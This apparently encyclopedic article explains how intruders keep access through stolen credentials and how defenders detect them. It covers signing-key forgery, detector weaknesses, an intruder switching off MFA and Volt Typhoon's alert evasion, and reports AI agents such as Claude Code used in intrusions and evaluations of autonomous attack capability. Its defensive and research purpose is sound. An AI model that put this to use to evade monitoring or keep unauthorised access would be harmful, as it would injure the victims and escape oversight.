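# Persistence and credential misuse by autonomous AI agents in cyber operations

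## Credentials, retained access and AI agents

Credential misuse is the use of somebody else's password, access token or cryptographic key to enter a computer system. Persistence is an intruder's continued access to a system after a restart, a password change or a partial clean-up. An intruder with a working credential can return at will and may never need to leave malicious software behind. Human intruders have long worked this way, but since 2025 some have passed much of the work to AI agents, programs in which a language model decides on each step and carries it out. These agents collect the same kinds of passwords, keys and tokens that people steal.

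### Kinds of credential

A credential is anything that proves identity to a system. What a thief can do with one depends a good deal on its kind.

A password is a secret that a person types at login, and anyone who knows it can try to log in as that person. Many organisations also use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof, such as a code from a phone or a tap on a hardware key, so a stolen password alone is not enough. A password that does work may give access to more than one system. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, companies often link their internal user directory to their cloud services so that staff need only one login, and an intruder with that login can then manage cloud resources as the employee.

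An API key is a long string that a program sends with each request to a service. The program usually doesn't have to go through a login page or give a second proof of identity, and many keys have no expiry date, so a stolen key can keep working until somebody cancels it, which can take years. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes intruders who entered a victim's systems in late 2025 with access keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS). Investigators suspect the keys first leaked in 2022, in a security incident at a password-management provider.

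A session token is a string that a service issues after login so that the user need not type the password again on every page. The browser usually stores it as a cookie. Because the service has already checked the password and second factor, anyone who copies the token can use the session without passing either check. OAuth tokens, which are similar, let one application act on a user's data in another. In the second half of 2025, a group that Google tracks as UNC6395 used OAuth tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift, a sales application, to export customer data in bulk from other companies' Salesforce accounts.

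A machine identity is an account that belongs to a program rather than a person, such as the service account for a nightly backup or the account of a pipeline that builds and publishes a company's software. It has its own keys or tokens, and no person is present to complete multi-factor authentication (MFA). Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* mentions that MFA coverage is often missing for service accounts and other non-human identities. Some cloud machines can also obtain tokens by themselves, such as a Microsoft Azure virtual machine with a "managed identity", which can request access tokens whenever it needs them. MITRE ATT&CK's *Valid Accounts* entry on cloud accounts explains that an intruder who takes over such a machine may also take the tokens and use them for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine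 or account to others.

A service uses a secret signing key to sign the tokens it issues. Other systems check a token's signature and, if it is valid, trust what the token contains. Anyone with a stolen signing key can forge a token for any user the service can issue tokens for, including administrators, without knowing any passwords.

Intruders can often use one stolen credential to find others. Google Cloud reports that intruders used stolen access tokens for GitHub, the code-hosting site, to read private repositories, where they found unprotected application and database tokens.

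### Two forms of persistence

MITRE ATT&CK defines persistence as the techniques adversaries use to "keep access to systems across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". The *Persistence* entry in Kaspersky's online encyclopedia also lists logouts and software updates as interruptions. Most of the techniques in ATT&CK's list fall into two groups that require different clean-up.

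In one group of persistence techniques, the intruder leaves something on a machine. It may be an implant, which is software that keeps the machine under the intruder's control, or a scheduled task, which is an instruction to the operating system to run a program at set times. The scheduled task restarts the program after a responder has stopped it. ATT&CK also lists programs in startup folders, scripts on web servers, browser extensions and changes to the firmware that runs before the operating system loads. Each of these is stored in a particular place, and a defender who finds it can remove it. Wiping the machine removes most of them, though firmware changes may survive.

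In the other group, the intruder keeps a valid way to log in. An intruder with enough privileges can create a new account, add a second set of credentials to an existing cloud account, enrol a device in the victim's MFA system or connect an application to the victim's online services. ATT&CK notes that a created account gives access without any remote access tool on the system. Keeping a stolen credential also counts. SPARTA, a catalogue of attacks on space systems, lists this as a separate technique, *Credentialed Persistence* (2023), which covers service accounts, user accounts and cryptographic keys.

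MITRE ATT&CK's *Valid Accounts* (2017, still updated) covers intruders' use of existing accounts. Accounts of people who have left an organisation suit intruders well because the original user is no longer there to notice odd activity. The entry lists dozens of groups and campaigns, including the Chinese state-backed group Volt Typhoon, for which it records valid credentials as the main means of persistence.

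The groups overlap somewhat. Many servers keep a file of the cryptographic keys that can be used to log in to an account, and an intruder who adds a key to that file has both altered a machine and gained a credential. The added key keeps working after the account's password is changed, until someone restores the file.

Intruders also combine implants with stolen credentials. Google Cloud describes an Iran-linked group, UNC1549, that stayed inside one victim's network for more than two years and took nearly a terabyte of proprietary data. The group had a backdoor called MINIBIKE and stolen credentials for the victim's virtual private network (VPN), the gateway for remote staff. Removing the backdoor alone would have left the VPN login working. Implants can also last a long time without stolen credentials. A group with links to a China-sponsored actor kept a backdoor on victims' servers for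 at least 18 months before anyone found it. Defenders have detectors for both methods, which check the machine for implants and login records for credential misuse.

### One intruder, three credentials

Suppose an intruder has infected a payroll clerk's laptop. The company's central login service issues signed tokens that the payroll system, the email system and everything else accept. The company does not use MFA yet. It discovers the infection and begins to clean up. Whether the intruder loses access depends on what they copied before the discovery.

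| Clean-up step | Intruder has only the clerk's password | Intruder has only the clerk's token | Intruder has the signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe and rebuild the laptop | Access continues | Access continues | Access continues |
| Reset the clerk's password | Access ends | Depends on the service | Access continues |
| Revoke the clerk's tokens | Access continues | Access ends | Access continues |
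| Replace the signing key and reject the old one | Access continues | Access ends | Access ends |

Rebuilding the laptop removes the implant and nothing else, because the credential now sits on the intruder's own computer.

A password reset stops new logins with the old password, but it doesn't always cancel tokens the service has already issued. Some services end every open session when a password changes, while others let each token run until it expires. An intruder who has logged in even once with the password also holds a token, so a responder who wants to block both routes resets the password and revokes the tokens together. Revoking the tokens alone achieves little, because an intruder who knows the password can log in again.

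Neither step helps against an intruder who has the signing key. That intruder does not use the clerk's password or token, and can forge a new token for the clerk, or for the head of finance, as often as needed. The company has to replace the key and make every system reject tokens signed with the old one, which also logs out all legitimate users. A system that accepted a forged token may also have opened its own session, which somebody must close separately. Replacing the key would not stop an intruder who had only the password, because that intruder could log in and receive a valid token signed with the new key.

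Windows networks have a well-known case of the signing-key problem. One account, krbtgt, holds the key that protects the whole domain's login tickets, and security staff call a ticket forged with that key a Golden Ticket. *What is persistence*, a short guide from the security firm SecureLayer7, states that such a ticket keeps working until defenders have rotated the key twice. The second rotation is needed because the system still accepts the previous key alongside the current one.

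MFA changes the first column most. An intruder can no longer get in with a password alone, but can still use a stolen token, or a forged one, which can include the claim that the user has passed the second check. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons H2 2025 Report* (2025) describes two thefts by the North Korean group UNC4899, which Google's incident-response firm Mandiant investigated between late 2024 and early 2025. In one of them, the group took long-term AWS access keys from an employee's computer. The keys were of little use because the victim required temporary credentials for anything sensitive, issued those only to users with an MFA device, and let nobody enrol a new device without an existing one. The evidence indicates that the group then stole the employee's session cookies. It used them to alter a web application's code and took several million dollars in cryptocurrency.

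In the other theft, MFA again stopped the group from using keys it had found, and the legitimate users approved none of its requests. But the account it had already stolen had administrative rights, so the group switched off the MFA requirement, went in, and switched the requirement back on to avoid attention. A credential with enough privileges can remove the checks on other credentials, so a clean-up has to cover the intruder's changes as well as the stolen credentials.

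### How many intrusions rest on identities

Intruders got in through what Mandiant calls identity issues in 83% of its cases from the second half of 2025 that involved major cloud platforms or software as a service (SaaS), meaning applications that a vendor hosts and customers use over the internet. The figure comes from Google Cloud's H1 2026 report, which Mechler and Lister (2026) presented in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* in March.

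That is a wide category. Attackers got in with stolen credentials in the narrow sense, belonging to people or machines, in 21% of the cases. Compromised third parties, including the Drift tokens, accounted for another 21%, phone calls that tricked staff for 17%, and email phishing for 12%. Software vulnerabilities accounted for only 2%. In 45% of the intrusions, the thieves took data without immediately attempting extortion, and these cases often had long dwell times (the time between entry and discovery).

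A second set of figures in the same report, covering incidents on Google's own cloud platform, seems to point the other way. Attackers got in through weak or absent credentials in 47.1% of incidents in the first half of 2025 and 27.2% in the second half, while flaws in third-party software rose to 44.5% and became the most common way in. Google suggests that its stricter default settings may have closed the easier routes, which is possible, but Google is not a neutral judge of its own settings.

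The two datasets measure different things. "Weak or absent" means a password that is easy to guess or was never set, so it excludes most of the phishing and token theft in Mandiant's count. The platform data also include a lot of opportunistic activity, such as hijacking servers to mine cryptocurrency, whereas Mandiant sees intrusions serious enough for the victim to call in investigators. The 83% figure is the better guide to who can stay inside an organisation with valid access, but it is not the share of all cloud attacks.

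The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks* quotes Microsoft's widely cited 2025 finding that more than 97% of identity attacks are password attacks. These are mostly automated guesses, which MFA largely blocks, so the figure measures attempts and doesn't show how successful intruders got in.

*Cloud and SaaS Environments Now Top Targets for Attackers* (Coker, 2026) reports findings from the security company Darktrace that intruders went mainly for account credentials in 2025, and that in the first half of 2026 they also went after cloud permissions, remote administration tools and non-human identities. Darktrace gives no share for non-human identities, and it sells products that watch for this kind of misuse.

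### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory. The model by itself only reads and writes text. A surrounding program offers it tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a connection to a cloud service, and carries out the actions the model writes. The program then returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. If a login fails, for example, the model may look for a different credential. The loop repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. The model can read only a limited amount of text at a time and does not by itself remember earlier runs, so the agent keeps notes outside the model, in files or a database. In an intrusion, the notes might list the machines the agent has found and the credentials it has collected, and a later run or another agent can continue from them.

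An agent can run on a rented server, keep its notes there, and reach the victim's network through ordinary logins. Stopping the agent does not revoke the credentials in those notes.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a shift during 2026 from intruders who asked chatbots for advice to intruders who gave models part of the operation. ATT&CK's page on valid accounts includes two such campaigns. In one, a breach of Mexican government systems, the intruder had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, log in to the victims' machines and services with compromised credentials. Microsoft (2026), in a summary of its yearly Digital Defense Report, describes the volume of AI-orchestrated activity as low and finds meaningful human direction in most complex intrusions. Agents that companies run for their own purposes also need credentials, and the same summary recommends that each agent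 have its own identity, rather than an employee's, and a named person who is accountable for it.

Persistence means retained access to a system, but people often call agents persistent when they mean that the agents keep working at a task after failures. That tendency is better called perseverance. An agent that tries forty stolen passwords and gets in with none of them has persevered without gaining persistence. Keeping a working API key for three years counts as persistence, even if the intruder makes no effort in that time. Perseverance still matters during a clean-up, because an agent that loses one account to a password reset may try the next credential in its notes.

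## How defenders detected stolen credentials and persistence before AI agents

Security teams built detectors to catch malicious programs, which behave much the same way on every machine, and human intruders, who need time to read and type. Each detection method relies on an assumption about the intruder and works as long as that assumption holds. Most large organisations use several methods together.

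### Signatures and indicators of compromise

The first antivirus programs, in the late 1980s, searched files for signatures, which are sequences of bytes that each appear in one malicious program and, ideally, nowhere else. An analyst picks a signature out of a captured virus and sends it to customers, whose scanners check every file for it. This method works only when intruders reuse code, so it can't protect the first victim.

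Virus writers soon undermined that assumption. From 1988 some viruses encrypted most of their code, which left a scanner only the short decryption routine to recognise. The first polymorphic viruses, which appeared in 1990, also changed the decryption routine with every copy, so two copies of one virus might share no useful sequence of bytes. According to Symantec's 1996 white paper *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*, antivirus companies often needed days or months to write the detection routine for a single polymorphic virus.

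The companies responded with generic decryption. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes it as a quick and cheap way to detect even the most complex polymorphic viruses. The scanner runs the suspect program in a simulated computer, waits for the virus to decrypt itself, and then searches the decrypted code for an ordinary signature. This works because the code under the encryption stays the same. Virus writers then produced metamorphic viruses, which rewrite that code too.

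Signatures are one kind of indicator of compromise, a reusable trace of an attack. Other kinds include the internet addresses and domain names that an implant contacts, and file hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Defenders discover an indicator in one intrusion, share it, load it into firewalls and security software elsewhere, and retire it when it is no longer useful. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023) ranks indicators by how hard they are for an intruder to change, using a scheme called the Pyramid of Pain. File hashes are at the bottom. A hash identifies one exact file, so it causes very few false alarms, but any change to the file produces a different hash. Addresses and domain names are a little harder to replace, and tools are harder still. The intruder's methods are at the top because they are the hardest to change, but they are also hard for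 defenders to work out.

Indicators of compromise, such as file hashes and IP addresses, cost little to use, and a small firm without a security team can use those that others have found. They are much less effective against stolen credentials. A stolen password leaves no file to hash, and if the intruder logs in from a newly rented server, its address will not be on any list of known malicious addresses.

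### Behavioural rules on endpoints

Behavioural rules describe what a program does, which polymorphism left unchanged when it altered the appearance of malicious code. Security software on an endpoint (a laptop, server or other machine on the network) records which programs start, which files they open and where they connect, and raises an alert when the record matches a rule. For example, a rule might cover a word processor that opens a command line, which then contacts an unfamiliar internet address. Ordinary documents hardly ever cause this, but many malicious ones do, whatever code they contain.

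Behaviour blocking is an old idea, but Symantec's *Hunting for Metamorphic* notes that it never became as popular as the antivirus scanner. Behavioural rules became standard in large organisations only in the 2010s, as part of endpoint detection and response products.

These rules assume that different intruders take recognisable steps in a stable order. But administrators take many of the same steps. Intruders often use the remote-management tools already installed on a network, a practice known as living off the land. Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, points out that defenders then need many rules to cover all the tools, and that some of those rules produce many false alarms during routine administration.

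Endpoint rules also detect only activity on the endpoint. If a thief copies a session token and uses it from another computer to read the victim's cloud email, nothing runs on the victim's machine at that point. The only trace may be in the email service's login records.

### Anomaly detection on logins

An anomaly detector builds a profile of normal logins during a training period and flags later logins that depart from it, so it needs no description of the attack. *Detecting malicious logins as graph anomalies* (Powell, 2019) applied this method to a group of highly privileged accounts on a working company network. Powell turned each day's logins into a graph, with computers as points and logins as arrows between them, and looked for computers that stood out against the user's history. The method detected a wide variety of simulated intruders, with significantly fewer false alarms than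 a rule that flags every login to a new machine.

This assumes the intruder is unfamiliar with the network. Someone who has just stolen an accountant's password doesn't know which servers the accountant normally uses and will probably try others while looking around.

Legitimate users also do unusual things, and they far outnumber intruders. Suppose a company records 10 million logins a day, and an intruder makes 10 of them. The company's detector catches 99% of malicious logins and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. On an average day it raises 9.9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in a thousand is real. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert, the company needs more than 100 analysts to review them all.

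This is the base-rate problem. When attacks are very rare, even a small error rate on legitimate logins produces far more false alarms than real detections. Raising the detection rate hardly helps because there are only 10 malicious logins to find, so lowering the false-alarm rate matters far more.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts per day | True alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
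| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | about 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, contrary to earlier thinking, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. The problem is a little milder than the table suggests, because an intrusion usually involves several malicious logins and one true alert may be enough to start an investigation. But an analyst still has to find that alert among the false alarms.

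Real login records contain many unusual but harmless logins. Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021), in *Hopper*, studied 15 months of records from the storage company Dropbox, with more than 780 million logins between internal machines. Even after they removed over 99% of these as meaningless or routine, flagging every login without a recent precedent would have produced more than 24,000 alerts. Harmless logins can lack a recent precedent when, for example, on-call staff log in to machines they rarely use or people return from long holidays.

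Their detector, Hopper, therefore looks beyond rarity for a chain of logins by one person that switches to somebody else's credentials and reaches a machine the person has not used before. Suppose an intruder on Alice's laptop logs in to a server as Alice, steals Bob's credentials there, and continues to a third machine as Bob. That chain meets both conditions. The records do not show who began a chain, so Hopper infers it from connected logins within 24 hours of each other. If Bob was on the same server that day, the last login could be his own. In unclear cases, Hopper scores how unusual the chain is and raises alerts for only the most suspicious, up to a limit the security team sets.

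Hopper caught 309 of 327 attacks, or 94.5%, with about nine false alarms a day. The best earlier method produced nearly eight times as many false alarms when it caught the same number. Hopper's false-alarm rate of 0.12% was slightly worse than the rate in the invented example above, but its alerts were manageable because filtering had left only about 7,400 logins a day to judge. The filtering also discards about 30 automated routes between machines, with over 16 million logins, so a company needs some other control for the service accounts on those routes.

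All but one of the attacks were simulations, because Dropbox knew of no real case on its network. The exception was an exercise by the company's red team, security staff who play the intruder. Half of the 18 misses came from wrong information about machines and their owners. In the other half, the simulated intruder kept to routes that the legitimate user had taken on at least three earlier days, so the assumption that an intruder would take unfamiliar routes failed.

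Ho and colleagues also assume that the attacker moves by hand, and they exclude malware that spreads by itself. The way teams use such a detector also depends on attackers working at human speed. A short daily list of alerts is useful if the intruder needs hours or days to reach anything valuable.

Results from one company may not carry over to others, and published results in this field have often been too optimistic. Larroche, of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, re-tested three widely cited login detectors (Hopper was not among them) on records from the Los Alamos National Laboratory. Of about 369.6 million events in the test data, 702 were malicious, or roughly two in a million. The best detector, Argus, scored 98.4% on a common measure that compares detection and false-alarm rates but ignores how rare attacks are. Its average precision, which reflects the share of alerts that are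 real, was 0.09%, whereas the original Argus paper had reported 32.27%.

Much of the gap comes from how researchers prepared the data. The Argus paper kept only logins that used one protocol, the one the test intruders used. Another paper dropped a random subset of the users the intruders had not compromised. A real defender can't do either, since nobody knows in advance which protocol or accounts an intruder will use. When Larroche counted only lateral movement on a second dataset, from a simulated company network, all three detectors did about as well as guessing.

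### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph records which events led to which others. Its points represent objects such as processes (running programs), files and network connections, and its arrows show how information passed between them. If a browser downloads a file, the file starts a process, and the process reads a list of passwords, the graph links these events even if they happen days apart. An analyst who finds one suspicious event can follow the arrows back to its cause and forward to its consequences.

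Investigators had used such graphs to reconstruct past attacks. In *HOLMES*, Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues (2018) used them to detect attacks in progress. Their system builds the graph from the operating system's audit records and compares it with patterns based on MITRE ATT&CK. Many patterns have prerequisites, which greatly reduce noise. For example, a newly opened command line counts as a foothold only if the graph connects it closely to an earlier sign of compromise. In one five-day collection of about 3 million events, the system flagged 86 suspicious steps.

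HOLMES then scores each connected chain. It divides an attack into seven stages, from the first compromise to the removal of traces, and gives each stage a severity: 2 for low, 6 for moderate, 8 for high, 10 for critical, and 1 if the stage is absent. It raises each severity to a power that grows from 1.1 for the first stage to 1.7 for the last, and multiplies the results. One incomplete attack had a critical first compromise, a low-severity foothold and a moderate last stage, which gives

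$$10^{1.1} \times 2^{1.2} \times 6^{1.7} \approx 608$$

A more complete attack can score over a million. Because the score is a product, a chain stands out only if it includes several stages.

Milajerdi and colleagues tested HOLMES on nine attacks that a professional red team had carried out on seven machines. The incomplete attack scored 608, the lowest of the nine, and the highest score for harmless activity was 338, so a threshold between the two separated attacks from harmless activity perfectly. However, they chose the threshold using the same data, which makes perfect separation easier to achieve. A two-week live test was harder, because they had to fix every setting beforehand and did not know when or how the red team would attack. They observed no missed attacks but some false alarms, which came from system administrators who had logged in remotely from addresses that HOLMES treated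 as untrusted. HOLMES attributed everything the administrators did afterwards to a suspicious outside source. In another two weeks with no attacks, it raised no alarms.

Chen, Huo and colleagues (2026) are less favourable about HOLMES and similar early systems. They write in *CyberClear* that these systems' expert-written rules covered too little and often led to many false positives. They make this point in a review of earlier work and do not report a new test of HOLMES.

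HOLMES assumes that the steps of an attack are causally connected and that the connections appear in the audit records. An intruder who enters at two separate points may produce two smaller chains, each with a lower score. The false alarms caused by administrators matter more for stolen credentials, because an administrator at home and a thief with the administrator's password both appear as a remote login followed by privileged commands, and the graph alone cannot distinguish them. Cloud customers also usually have no audit records from the provider's operating systems, so the graph may stop where an intruder uses a stolen token.

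### Honeytokens

A honeytoken is a fake credential that a defender plants so that any use of it raises an alarm. It might be a cloud access key in a configuration file, or a password for an administrator account that nobody needs. The key or account grants no useful access, but the service records every attempt to use it. If each honeytoken is unique and the defender notes where they planted it, an alarm also indicates which file or machine the intruder has accessed.

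Bait is older than most of the other methods. At Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in the 1980s, the astronomer Clifford Stoll planted files about an invented defence project to keep an intruder connected long enough to trace the connection. The word "honeytoken" for this kind of bait came into use around 2003.

Honeytokens largely avoid the base-rate problem. No employee or program has a reason to use the fake credential, so the 10 million ordinary logins in the example above would not trigger an alert. False alarms still happen, for instance when a company's own security scanner finds and tests the credential, but they are few enough to check one by one.

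Like login anomaly detection, honeytokens rely on the intruder being unfamiliar with the network, searching it for credentials and being unable to tell planted ones from real ones. An intruder who already has everything they need may never touch a honeytoken, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nobody is there. An alarm also does not revoke any real credentials the intruder may have collected.

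### SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon

Two intrusions by human teams show how much intruders could do with valid credentials before AI agents. In the first, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management product from SolarWinds. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), dates the activity to at least March 2020. The campaign became public that December.

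Indicators worked against the hidden code, which was an implant. By 15 December, companies had redirected the domain it contacted, which made the implant useless from then on. But the alert warned that the compromise would probably continue where the intruders had already set up other channels. In some cases they had got in without Orion, by guessing passwords or using poorly secured administrative credentials.

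In some networks, the SolarWinds attackers stole the key used to sign the organisation's login tokens. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* explains that they could then forge tokens that Microsoft's cloud services accepted without a password or a second factor. They also added their own credentials to existing application accounts, which gave them another way back in.

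A service accepts a forged token like any other, but defenders can detect it because it didn't begin with a login at the organisation's own login system. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* therefore recommends searching for logins to cloud services that have no matching event in the organisation's records. According to the alert, a token that lasts 24 hours is also suspicious, because most organisations issue tokens that last an hour. So is a token issued and first used at the same time, because a person normally takes a few seconds to use it.

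The same alert recommends a check for "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two places too far apart for a person to have travelled between them in the time between logins. Staff who use a VPN can trigger this check by accident. The intruders often rented servers in the victim's country, which made a login's location less informative.

Microsoft's standard licences kept audit records for only 90 days, according to CISA. A more expensive licence extended this to a year but could not recover records that had already been deleted. Nine months passed between the earliest known activity and the public disclosure, so many victims no longer had records from the first months to compare. If an organisation found that the intruders had used their access, CISA expected that fully evicting them would require disconnecting the network from the internet for three to five days.

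The Chinese group Volt Typhoon used less malware and stayed longer. CISA's 2024 advisory on the group describes intrusions at American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In some of them, the group had kept access for at least five years. US agencies believe it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, so it had little reason to steal data or do anything else that might attract attention.

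Volt Typhoon typically got in through a flaw in a firewall or similar device, obtained an administrator's credentials, and then connected through the victim's own VPN. It used some malware, including on hijacked home and office routers that relayed its traffic, but rarely ran any inside the victim's network. Its operators instead typed commands into tools already on the machines, sometimes adjusting and repeating a command several times. This left few files for signatures to match, and much of the activity looked like ordinary administration.

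Volt Typhoon also studied its victims, including their security measures and how their staff normally behaved. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen credentials outside working hours to avoid setting off alerts about unusual account activity. Login anomaly detection relies on intruders not knowing what is normal on the network, but Volt Typhoon probably knew this after years of access.

The group kept its access current by repeatedly stealing credentials. It often copied the entire central directory of a Windows network, which holds the usernames and scrambled passwords of every account in the domain. At one victim, it probably copied the directory from three of the servers that held it over a period of four years. At another, it took two copies in nine months. Each copy could supply the new passwords of staff who had changed theirs since the last one.

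## First tests of attacking agents and malware that calls a language model, 2023 to 2026

Volt Typhoon's operators chose and typed each command themselves. Since 2023, researchers have tested how much of that work a language model can do, first on small puzzles and later on networks of dozens of machines. Malware that sends requests to a language model while it runs appeared in 2025. The tests and the malware both use a model in an intrusion, but they give it very different amounts of control.

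### From puzzles to networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tracked their hacking abilities since 2023. Most early tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system or solve another security puzzle to find a hidden string of text. In 2024 the best models could barely complete the beginner-level challenges, and no model completed an expert-level one before April 2025. By April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level challenges 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

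Capture-the-flag challenges usually involve one machine or none, so their results reveal little about lateral movement. Singer, Lucas and colleagues therefore built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 machines each for *Incalmo* (2025). The agent had to copy sensitive files in 10 of them and gain full control of key machines in the other 30. One network imitates that of the credit agency Equifax, where intruders broke into web servers in 2017, found unencrypted credentials on one of them and used these to enter the company's databases. A system passed the test on a network if it reached at least one target in any of five attempts.

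The researchers first tried existing attack systems on 10 of the networks. In most of these systems, the model wrote every command itself. Nearly all the systems made no progress. The best combination, a simple command-line setup with an expert-written prompt and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, passed only 3 of the full set of 40 networks.

The logs of that setup, which the researchers also ran with models from OpenAI and Google, show several reasons for its failures. Between 47% and 90% of what it did, depending on the model and network, had nothing to do with any path to a target, such as guessing login passwords or attacking services that had no flaw. It got between 6% and 41% of the relevant tasks wrong. An early mistake also kept it from finding later steps, since an agent that fails to break into a web server never sees the credentials stored there.

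The setup was also bad at keeping access. It often left no implant and repeated the original break-in for each command, which became less reliable with every machine in the chain. Sometimes it used SSH, the standard protocol for remote logins, but firewalls blocked that on most of the networks. The output of old commands also piled up in the text the model had to read. One run of 108 commands produced about 158,000 characters, and a single command accounted for more than 30,000 of them, all file paths. A clue found on one machine may not matter until many commands later, on another machine, when it is buried under the output of other commands.

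In Singer and colleagues' own system, Incalmo, the model instead chooses among five tasks: scan a network, search a machine for information, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, or copy data out. Ordinary programs carry out the tasks, while others record what the system has found, work out possible routes and maintain contact with implants on captured machines. With Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo passed the test on 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each.

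On the Equifax network, the first web server that Incalmo captured yielded nothing useful. The model chose another and ordered a search, in which a fixed program looked through common folders and found unencrypted SSH credentials. The model decided to use them to take over the databases, and Incalmo copied the data from all 48. When the researchers replaced all five task programs with agents built on an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system failed on all three networks they tried. They saw promise in the agents for every task except the search for information, which is the task that finds credentials.

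The 37 passes reflect the whole system, not Sonnet 4 alone. None of the 10 models that Singer and colleagues tried passed any of 10 networks without the five ready-made tasks, but even small models passed most networks with them. In all three failures, the planner needed to run a second scan from inside the network, which it did not seem to understand. It also sometimes stopped after one target, and Incalmo captured every target on only 9 of the 40 networks.

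### The 32-step company network

AISI's main test of a whole intrusion is The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts inside the network without credentials, as The Decoder reported, and has to steal some to move on. Its goal is to copy data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the test's 32 steps as a chain that includes stealing credentials, moving laterally and establishing further access.

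AISI counts a run as complete only if the model finishes all 32 steps, a stricter standard than Singer and colleagues used. Each run may use up to 100 million text tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, not login tokens). During long runs, the surrounding program condenses earlier text so that the model can continue.

| Model | Date of report | Average steps (of 32) | Complete runs (of 10) |
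|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | – | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The first complete run came in April 2026. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had doubled the number of complete runs. That version was also the first to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed there, though it got stuck in the office part of the network rather than on the industrial machinery.

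In a long chain of steps, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly increases the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended a run, a model that completed 3 of 10 runs would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time, because $0.963^{32} \approx 0.3$. A model that completed 6 of 10 would need about 98.4%. This shows why the number of complete runs can double within weeks, but the percentages are not estimates of either model's skill, because real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry.

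GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's view. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3's single complete run matters more than its low average suggests, because an intruder can start many runs and needs only one to work. Runs are also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length run at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, costs $1.19 per run but gets less far.

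GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that a model may stall like this because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. The step counts also don't measure how often a missing or forgotten credential was the obstacle. Singer and colleagues' logs are still better evidence of this, but they come from models now well over a year old.

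By July 2026, The Decoder had reported that two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, almost completed the full simulation. That month, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs of seven models.

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, and worked with the security company Irregular to evaluate it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used a different set of ten multi-stage attack scenarios. Astra's average success rate was 59%, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it solved nine of the scenarios at least once. It scored 100% on shorter network attack tasks. On the tasks that Irregular groups under evasion, it scored 52%, against 51% for Sol.

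OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model the company's highest cyber rating, "Critical", mainly because it can find and exploit unknown software flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Neither The Last Ones nor Singer and colleagues' networks had anyone defending them. An agent could try hundreds of stolen passwords on every machine without triggering a response, so these success rates are weak evidence of how agents would perform against companies that monitor their logins. Monitoring can detect this kind of activity. When AISI had AI agents look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, its monitoring flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials, meaning to act as another account.

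The research organisation RAND also wants tests with active defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that an AI model used the progress a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. A victim that cleans up only partly may therefore leave a way in for an agent that had no part in the first intrusion. Investigators would then find it harder to work out which intruder did what.

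### Malware that calls a model

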